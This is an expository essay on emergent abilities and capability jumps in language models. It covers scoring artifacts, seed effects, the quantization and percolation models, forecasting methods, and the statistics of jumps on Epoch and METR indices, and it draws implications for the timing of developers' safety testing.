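Unlike loss spikes and grokking, emergent abilities first drew attention in comparisons between training runs of models that differed mainly in size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which smaller language models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models.

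"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" measures scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. On simple sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at about 10^23. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested changing it. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute.

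Wei and colleagues compared these jumps to phase transitions. If the comparison holds, the transitions are tuned, because developers choose how much compute to use. The thresholds also depend on other choices, and better training data can lower them.

### A jump in ability or in the score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. If a model gets each token (a word or word fragment) of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

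| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens in ten | Answers with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

When accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers rises from 11% to 60%. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so it scores zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

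Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scores jumped as the models grew when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they gave credit for the probability a model assigned to the right answer, instead of checking only its first choice.

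"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed there appeared under two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. That doesn't mean 92% of the jumps would vanish under a different score.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where models don't have to get a long answer exactly right.

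Later results support this doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared accuracy with two continuous scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar test. All three measures began to improve only after the model's overall training loss fell below a certain value. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found that jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense still appeared with a continuous score.

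Scores that give partial credit can mislead too. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit off by one, so a digit-by-digit score treats them as equally good, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. Smooth improvement in such a score may not reflect progress towards being able to add.

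Schaeffer and colleagues were right that strict scoring can turn gradual progress into a jump, but some jumps remain when the score is changed. Some abilities do appear abruptly, as Wei and colleagues reported, though that doesn't mean nobody can forecast them.

Where scoring causes the jump, forecasting it is fairly easy. A developer can extrapolate accuracy per token and raise it to the power of the number of tokens in the answer, though small errors grow. With ten tokens, a forecast of 93% to 97% per token becomes 48% to 74% for the whole answer. Such a jump involves no avalanche, because it comes from applying a steep formula to one smoothly changing quantity. Its size also depends on the length of the answer, so jump sizes collected from many tests would partly reflect test design.

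### Identical models with different outcomes

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds. In one experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

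At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, a high one for models that could handle the longer numbers and a low one for models that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of models scoring above 20% and the average score of those models both rose gradually.

Someone who trains a single model at each size could mistake this gradual change for a threshold. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 30% at one size and 70% at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 49% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like a jump. There is a 9% chance of the opposite, and a 42% chance that both succeed or both fail. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some seeds produced a jump and others a nearly straight line on the same task.

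The experiments also had a real threshold, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, where the successful cluster suddenly appeared. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use.) Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. The threshold was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a study with one model per size would put it in the wrong place.

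The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so they are not just a scoring effect. They also appeared in larger models. The researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture.

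When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster of models still scored close to zero, while another reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the data.

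The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, but not in the general training loss. However, these models were relearning something the original models could already do, and the main difference between the clusters was whether a model answered in the multiple-choice format. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how a language model first acquires knowledge or reasoning.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from scratch with ten different seeds. One task was to supply the last token of a repeated sequence. All ten models learned this at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between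 seeds.

The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the change was abrupt even when measured with a continuous score.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the attention heads just before and just after the jump. Some heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on useful tokens, such as the preceding one. The researchers then copied the later attention patterns into up to 16 heads of the earlier checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the new attention patterns produced the ability.

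Baherwani and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they knew the right pattern. Each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped whenever the network learned another output bit. In a harder version, where each output bit depended on eight input bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

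These results suggest that the loss stays flat while the network searches for a pattern and drops when it finds one. In this account, nothing has to build up before the drop, as sand does before an avalanche. For training to have avalanches, one discovery would have to trigger others. The heads do learn complementary patterns at about the same time, and in the models Howe studied, one head formed before the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared. But that is a chain of two events, while a sandpile has chains of widely varying lengths. To test for such chains, researchers would have to change one head early in training and count how many others change as a result.

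The effect of the seed varies. All 30 of Howe's models, which had identical settings, gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Baherwani and colleagues used mostly elementary tasks and single test questions. Different questions of the same type became solvable at different times, so the average over a long test would probably rise more gradually than their curves.

### Jump sizes in the quantization model

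If networks learn individual skills abruptly, why does the overall loss fall so smoothly as models grow? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. What a network learns consists of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first.
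3. The frequency with which text requires each skill follows a power law. With the skills ranked from most to least used, the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive constant.

In the simplest version, learning any skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever that skill is needed. The drop in average loss from learning skill k is then

s_k = s_1 × k^(−(1+a)).

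To get the distribution of these drops, count how many are at least as large as some size s. Since the drops shrink with k, this is the value of k at which s_k equals s:

k = (s / s_1)^(−1/(1+a)).

The density of sizes is the rate at which this count falls as s increases, so it is proportional to s^(−τ), with

τ = 1 + 1/(1+a).

With a = 0.5, the exponent τ is about 1.67. With a = 1 it is exactly 3/2, the value for a critical branching process, although no skill in this model triggers another. The power law comes entirely from how often text requires each skill.

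The table shows the drops for a = 0.5. The last column gives the part of the loss that further learning could still remove.

| Skill learned | Drop in loss, relative to the first | Removable loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 62% |
| 10th | 3.2% | 24% |
| 100th | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| 1,000th | 0.003% | 2.4% |

A histogram of these drops would resemble one of sandpile avalanches, with many small events and a few enormous ones. But in the quantization model the largest drop comes first and every later one is smaller, while a sandpile at its critical point can produce its largest avalanche so far at any time. The longer a sandpile is observed, the larger its largest recorded avalanche usually is.

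This makes extrapolating from small events to large ones misleading. Suppose a forecaster records the drops from skills 101 to 1,000, finds that they fit a power law well, and assumes that future drops will follow the same distribution. The forecaster would expect about half of the next 900 drops to be larger than the median so far, but all of them would be smaller than the smallest one on record. Anyone who finds a power law in jump sizes should also check whether the sizes have a trend over time.

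If the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is used in text, the kth most common skill takes k^(1+a) times as long to learn as the most common one. With a = 0.5 and 100 steps for the first skill, the tenth takes about 3,200 steps and the hundredth 100,000. A forecaster who knew a skill's rank could therefore use the model to estimate when the skill would appear, without knowing the sizes of earlier jumps.

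Learning a rare skill would again barely change the average loss. However, a test of only the thousandth most common skill would show the same change from failure to success as a test of the most common one.

### Evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Each subtask was to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. The order was less regular when the researchers varied the number of parameters, possibly because the starting weights affected which subtasks a network learned.

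The results for language models are less clear than those for the artificial task. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. The loss on a few tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They attribute this to predictions that draw on many skills at once. That may be right, but a language model that learned everything gradually would also improve at several sizes. The losses on individual tokens also did not fall into two separate groups, as they had in the artificial task.

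The average loss of the first six Pythia models fell with model size as a power law with exponent 0.083. If that exponent is a, the sizes of the drops in loss follow a power law with exponent τ = 1.92, and the tenth drop is 8% as large as the first. These values are theoretical predictions, because nobody has counted the drops directly.

Two papers question details of the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of skills from how training data cluster, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. If so, the drops in loss overlap and are harder to tell apart.

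There is better evidence that models acquire skills in a predictable order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found a consistent order across model families, although the timing varied. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer designs. During training, the models' predictions came to reflect the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences.

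This regularity is hard to reconcile with a sandpile in which any grain can start an avalanche of any size. But the regularity doesn't show that frequency determines the order in which models learn skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* instead emphasizes that models learn simple skills before the more complex ones that combine them.

### Emergence as a tuned transition

Percolation is a standard example of a tuned phase transition. As links form between randomly chosen pairs in a large set of separate points, the clusters are small at first. Once the density of links passes a critical value, one cluster suddenly begins to take in a large share of the points.

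Lubana and colleagues used this idea to predict when a transformer would learn which words can go together. They invented a language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. A sentence could pair an entity only with properties from its own class. The training text showed only some of the allowed pairs, and the model had to infer the rest.

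Each pair in the training text links an entity to a property. Suppose a man and a lawyer share several properties, and the man is also paired with "tall". A model can then infer that a lawyer may be tall, even if the text never pairs the two. Such inferences can only follow existing links, so the model can generalize across a whole class only after most of the class has joined one cluster.

For a class with E entities and K properties, this happens when the number of links reaches about

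√(E × K).

Each class in the main experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties. The threshold is therefore about 402 links out of 162,000 possible pairs, or 0.25%. The formula also predicts that if the number of properties quadruples, the model will need twice as much training before it starts to generalize.

When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the point at which the model began to use the right descriptions scaled with the square root of that number, as predicted. An earlier jump, when the model learned the grammar, didn't move, which makes sense because the grammar was the same in every version.

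The theory did not explain every ability. The model also had to unscramble sentences. For sentences that described a property, the point in training when it learned to do this scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties delayed it by a factor of eight instead of two. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They suspect the model also had to learn some other mechanism, but they have no explanation for these exponents.

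This is a tuned transition because the amount of training data controls the number of links, and nothing removes links to return the model to the threshold. A forecaster would therefore estimate how many links the data contain and how many the ability requires.

The experiment shows that a theory can predict how a threshold moves when researchers design the data, but nobody knows how to count the relevant entities, properties and links in ordinary text. Several narrower abilities improved soon after the model learned the grammar or the rules for combining words, so a test of such a shared structure could give an earlier warning than separate tests of each ability.

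### Forecasts made before an ability appears

Forecasting a jump from small models alone is difficult because their scores are all near zero and show no trend. Snell and colleagues address this by finetuning the small models, or training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models that only see a few examples in a prompt, and more finetuning data lowers that scale further.

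They describe a model's score with two straight lines that meet at the point of emergence:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the model's general training loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the rate of improvement after emergence. E is the loss at which the ability appears. It depends on the number of finetuning examples, D, as

E(D) = C + m(log D)^r,

where C, m and r are constants. After fitting the formula to finetuned models, the researchers set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should succeed without finetuning.

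Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked its forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss at emergence was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It still succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than emergence required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on the common-sense test.

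In a harder case, the researchers forecast when Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve the programming problems in a test called APPS. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. There is no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

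*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that forecasts much further ahead by giving small models part of the answer. The help may be the beginning of a worked solution, a worked solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on the choice of each token. With enough help even weak models get some answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases.

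The method fits accuracy with an S-shaped curve whose input is

β₁C + β₂H + β₃.

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the three β values are constants. Adding a fixed amount of help therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. The researchers measure small models at many levels of help, fit one curve to all the results, and then set H to zero for a larger model.

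The main test used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three difficult tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is strong evidence against the claim that small models contain no information about emergent abilities. But the main test relied on a stronger model that could see the solutions, and such a model may not exist for an ability that no current model has. van Adrichem and colleagues' main comparison also excluded cases in which every model scored zero without help, so the results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

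If otherwise identical models can gain or miss an ability depending on their random seeds, even a perfect forecasting method can give only a probability that the next model will have it. The GSM8K forecast targeted a single training run, so it can't show how much the result would vary between seeds.

Within a training run, signs inside the network can forecast a jump better than partial success on the task. In Howe's 30 models, early improvements in copying barely correlated with when the jump came (−0.03), but the formation of the relevant attention head predicted the timing well. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, without changing it, in two new settings, one with a wider model and sparser repetition and one with a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step range in 19 of 20 runs.

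The same head also appeared before the ability in two generations of OLMo, a separate family of language models. In OLMo 2, it had formed within the first billion tokens of training, when the model still couldn't continue a repeated sequence. The public checkpoints are too far apart to test precise forecasts, but the order matches the one in Howe's small models.

All of these methods track a particular ability up to the point where it appears, as a forecaster would for a tuned transition. None uses the sizes of earlier jumps. They require a test for the ability, a set of solutions, or knowledge of the parts of the network involved. For abilities that nobody has thought to test, a forecaster can only look at how often large jumps have occurred before.

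## The sizes of capability jumps across AI models

In May 2026, Runchey proposed studying the sizes of past capability jumps instead of fitting another curve to the trend. Nobody appears to have published an adequate fit of a size distribution to jumps between AI models, and the existing data series are too short to support one. They are long enough to make a very heavy tail unlikely, but only on one scale of measurement.

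### Runchey's test

Forecasters usually plot the best score at each date, fit a line or curve, and extend it. Runchey argues that this makes sense only if jumps have a typical size, as in something like a bell curve. If jump sizes follow a power law with an exponent between about 1 and 3, a few large jumps dominate progress, and forecasters should estimate how often such jumps occur. If the distribution has another kind of heavy tail, such as a lognormal's, they should look for the process that produces it.

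The test needs data with four properties:

- **Enough events.** Runchey asks for at least a few hundred.
- **A wide range of sizes.** The largest jumps should be at least 100 to 1,000 times the smallest.
- **Uniform driving.** The inputs that play the part of falling grains must be interchangeable.
- **A stable measure of size.** A jump of a given size must mean the same thing throughout the record.

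He considers three possible records, and none has all four.

| Record | Enough events | Wide range of sizes | Uniform driving | Stable measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New best scores on benchmarks | Yes, thousands | Probably | No | No |
| Gains per doubling of compute | No, 25 to 30 since about 2010 | Unknown | Only within one type of model | Depends on the tests |
| Publicly visible advances | No, about a dozen | Nobody can measure it | Undefined | No |

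Many record scores on benchmarks are available, but the size of each gain depends on how far scores already are from the maximum. The first good model on a new test can gain 30 percentage points, while a later one gains a fraction of a point because scores are already at 95%. Analysts can rescale the scores, which adds an assumption, or compare only tests of the same age, which discards data.

Compute is a more natural equivalent of the falling grain. But a unit of compute spent on a neural network in the 1980s did not have the same effect as one spent on a transformer, and the transformer era includes only 15 to 30 of the largest training runs. Runchey treats the enormous range of compute as evidence of the required wide range of sizes. That seems to be a mistake, because the requirement is about the size of the capability gains, which could be similar at every scale of compute.

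Public advances, such as the release of ChatGPT, are closest to what people mean by a jump. They have no agreed unit of size, and it isn't clear whether the grains would be research results, engineering hours or money.

### Jumps in other technologies

The research project AI Impacts has collected a longer record of jumps outside AI. It measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. If a metric had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 50 at once, that is a 50-year jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events across 37 trends that clearly brought more than a century of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which also includes less clear-cut cases, counts 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them at least 100 years.

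If jumps of ten years or more followed a power law in size, these two counts would imply an exponent of about 1.35, which gives a heavier tail than a critical branching process. But an exponential distribution in which jumps exceed the ten-year minimum by 110 years on average would give the same counts, so the counts can't distinguish between the two distributions.

The sample also favours large jumps. AI Impacts (2015) explains that the researchers picked trends they thought might contain large jumps, and offers the resulting frequency only as a loose upper bound. AI Impacts (2019) also expects the case studies to be heavily skewed towards large jumps. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes an advance look larger when the earlier trend was slow. A gain of ten units is a 10-year jump if the record had been rising by one unit a year, and a 1,000-year jump if it had been rising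 by a hundredth of a unit a year.

### Seventeen steps since GPT-4

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch AI fits one line to leading reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and another to leading models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6.

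The table lists the reasoning models that took the lead, their gains over the previous leader, and their distances from the reasoning line. The gains and distances are calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

| Model | Released | Gain over previous leader | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 6.6 | −0.7 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 6.0 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
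| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2.4 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 3.2 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

The typical distance from the line is about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. The largest, for GPT-5 Pro, is about eight weeks.

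These small residuals leave out the biggest change in the record, the jump from one trend line to the other, because Epoch AI fits the two kinds of model separately. Compared with the older line, o1-mini scored 4 points too high and o1 scored 8.4 points too high, which put o1 about 16 months ahead at the old rate. That is a real jump, but far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires to count one.

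Four models without reasoning also took the lead between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1-mini, with gains of 0.3 to 1.2 points. That makes 17 gains in all, with a median of 2.0 points and a maximum of 3.4 times the median. If the gains were independent draws from a power law with exponent 1.5, the chance that none would exceed 3.4 times the median would be about 0.5%. The chance would be 24% with an exponent of 2.5 and 18% with an exponential distribution. The gains are therefore evidence against an exponent near 1.5, but they can't distinguish a power law with exponent 2.5 from an exponential distribution.

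Even this overstates the evidence. The two largest steps were consecutive and came from the same change in method, so they were hardly independent, and a power law with a low cutoff would also lack very large steps. The series has too few events and too narrow a range of sizes to meet Runchey's standards, with 17 events and the largest 23 times the size of the smallest. At the recent rate of about seven new leaders a year, reaching 300 events would take another 40 years.

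### Changes of slope

Progress on the index has also sped up. Epoch AI found that two straight lines meeting in April 2024 best fit the scores up to December 2025, with the rate rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The evidence for a break is fairly strong, but its date and size are uncertain. When the researchers resampled the data, 90% of the estimates put the break between March 2023 and August 2024 and the speed-up between 1.3 and 3.1 times.

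Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early data on each of four measures of ability, then scored their predictions of later data. On three of the measures, the best predictions again came from a pair of lines, one for each kind of model, with a one-off jump between them and a rate of improvement two to three times faster afterwards. Several accelerating curves predicted the later data nearly as well.

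The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, a setting that developers have not trained for much. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training and a computer can check answers automatically. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

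### Minutes or doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing, as estimated from a fitted curve. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the whole series and every 131 days since 2023. With an older set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so the choice of tasks alone changes the measured rate by about a quarter.

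Epoch AI's copy of the older series contains 12 record-setting steps between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons gives a doubling time of 173 days. The models lie between half a doubling below this line and two-thirds of a doubling above it, which makes them between 13 weeks late and 16 weeks early relative to the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 is the furthest ahead, with a horizon of 4.8 hours, but METR's range for it is 1.8 to 20 hours, so its lead is well within the measurement error.

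These steps look heavy-tailed when measured in minutes but not in doublings. The largest step is 127 minutes, more than nine times the median of 13.5. In doublings, the largest is 1.13, less than three times the median of 0.41.

Steady exponential growth alone can produce the difference. If every new model multiplied the horizon by the same factor, the jumps, measured in minutes, would be spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, which is a power law with exponent 1. An analyst could fit that law well and conclude that progress comes in avalanches, even though every model had improved by the same percentage. Anyone who reports a heavy tail in AI progress therefore has to state the unit, as with earthquakes, and also remove the trend first.

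### How measurement distorts jumps

Test ceilings can make a large jump look small. Many indices assume that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI uses this formula for an index of mathematics tests. With a = 1, a gain of one unit in θ raises a score from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

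Converting scores back into θ removes this compression, but a single lucky answer can then look like a jump when a model is near the test's ceiling. On a test of 100 equally difficult questions, one more correct answer raises the estimate of θ by 0.04 if the model had 50 right, and by 0.70 if it had 98. With a perfect score, the estimate has no upper limit.

Leading models are already close to these ceilings. In February, METR (2026) described its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model's horizon jumped from 12 hours to several weeks, METR could report little more than that it exceeded 16 hours.

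Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the level of most of the benchmarks in its version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, Anthropic found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model it used as the breakpoint in the trend. The highest figure comes from the latest breakpoint, which leaves very few models from which to estimate the subsequent slope.

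Irregular release dates can also create jumps. Epoch AI found that models since GPT-4 have held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 held it for 352 days. If capability rose at a steady 14 points a year, it would rise 1.9 points in seven weeks, almost exactly the median step. Much of the variation in step size could therefore reflect how long developers waited between releases.

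A model's residual also depends on which date is used. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. On its release date, o3 was 1.4 points above the reasoning line. If it had the same score when it was announced, it would have been 5.9 points above the line, the largest residual in the series.

Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models, so the most recent step appears in only some versions of the index. In its analysis of how long models led, Claude Fable 5 had 161.0 points, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro, so it never took the lead. In the September scores, it had 162.5 and was ahead. Each of these scores is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, which is more than almost every step in the record.

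Unreleased models can make capability jumps look larger or smaller in the public record than they were inside the company. A company that makes three internal advances of 2 points each and releases only the last model shows the public one jump of 6. Releasing weaker versions first can instead make one large advance look like several small steps. METR warns that its series is not a complete record of the most capable models. Globaia reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found a faster trend than the company had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. A developer with complete internal records could measure the jumps much more accurately than an outside analyst.

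### The case for smooth trends

Some forecasts from trend curves have been accurate. The rate of 15.5 points a year came from data ending in December 2025. Extending it from the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model in November 2025, gives 161.7 points for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, so the forecast was low by about three weeks' progress. METR's exponential has a longer record. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted six years of models much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown.

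The same forecasting method would have failed two years earlier. Extending the old rate of 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 gives about 146 points for June 2026, which is roughly 17 points too low, or more than a year of progress at the new rate. Trend curves have worked well while AI methods stayed the same, but badly when those methods changed.

However, this failure does little to support Runchey's approach. The steps up to the summer of 2024 were all 1.2 points or less, so a distribution fitted to them would have been little help in predicting what followed. Most of the error also built up gradually, from a long run of faster steps. A change in the usual rate of progress can matter as much as a rare large jump, and neither a fixed trend nor a fixed distribution of jumps allows for it.

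Epoch AI forecast with 90% confidence that a new leader in mid-November 2026 would score between 164 and 174 points on its index. Its method treats extreme scores as only slightly more likely than a bell curve would, so a score far outside that range would be evidence for a heavier tail. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a new statistical method on 4 November, and scores from the new version may not be comparable with the forecast.

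A single ability can also change abruptly while the index rises smoothly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while Claude Fable 5, released less than seven months later, solved 88%. No new leader in that period gained more than 3.2 points on the index. A dangerous ability could improve this fast while the overall trend stayed the same.

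### What the tail would change for safety testing

Suppose a developer knows the median jump size and wants the probability that the next jump will be more than r times the median. Half of all jumps exceed the median, so if jump sizes follow a power law from the median upwards, this probability is ½ × r^(−(τ − 1)). If they follow an exponential distribution, it is 2^(−r). The last column gives the jump size, in multiples of the median, that the next jump has a 1% chance of exceeding.

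| Distribution | Next jump over 10 medians | At least one in seven jumps | Exceeded with 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, τ = 1.5 | 16% | 70% | 2,500 medians |
| Power law, τ = 2.5 | 1.6% | 11% | 14 medians |
| Exponential | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7 medians |

A jump ten times the median size would be about 20 points on Epoch AI's index, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A new model takes the lead on the index about seven times a year.

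Some developers have scheduled tests for dangerous abilities after a set increase in compute or a set period of time. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, and every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these numbers are only examples.

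The rule suits steady progress. At 14 points a year, a model gains 3.5 points in three months, and testing twice as often halves the gain between tests. If jumps are heavy-tailed, testing twice as often roughly halves the chance that a rare large jump falls between one test and the next, but it does not make the jump smaller. More frequent tests would still shorten the time a dangerous ability goes unnoticed.

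Training compute can also be the wrong trigger for a rule. The two largest steps on the index came with reasoning models, when developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. A rule that counted only initial training compute could have missed both. When the random seed decides whether a model gains a dangerous ability, no compute threshold can separate the models that have it from those that don't.

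A developer can instead keep a safety margin by adding protections while a model is still some distance below the dangerous level. If jump sizes follow an exponential distribution, the margin would have to be about 13 index points, or nearly a year of progress, to keep the risk that the next jump crosses it to 1%. If they follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5, it would have to be about 27 points, or nearly two years. With an exponent of 1.5, it would have to be about 5,000 points. No developer could keep a margin that large, so the only safeguard would be to test every new model, and checkpoints during its training, before anyone used it, even inside the company.

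The 17 steps on the index make the last case unlikely for general ability, but we can't tell from them whether the right margin is one year or two. For a particular dangerous ability, the margin depends on how that ability jumps, and the FrontierMath scores suggest a single ability can rise much faster than the index. To set it, developers would need a record of repeated tests of the ability itself. Until they have one, the cautious choice is to keep the larger margin and also test each model.

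## Self-improvement as a chain reaction

A safety margin based on past jumps works only while the process behind the jumps stays the same. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If each improvement makes further ones easier to find, one improvement could lead to a series of others, and earlier jumps would be a poor guide to later ones.

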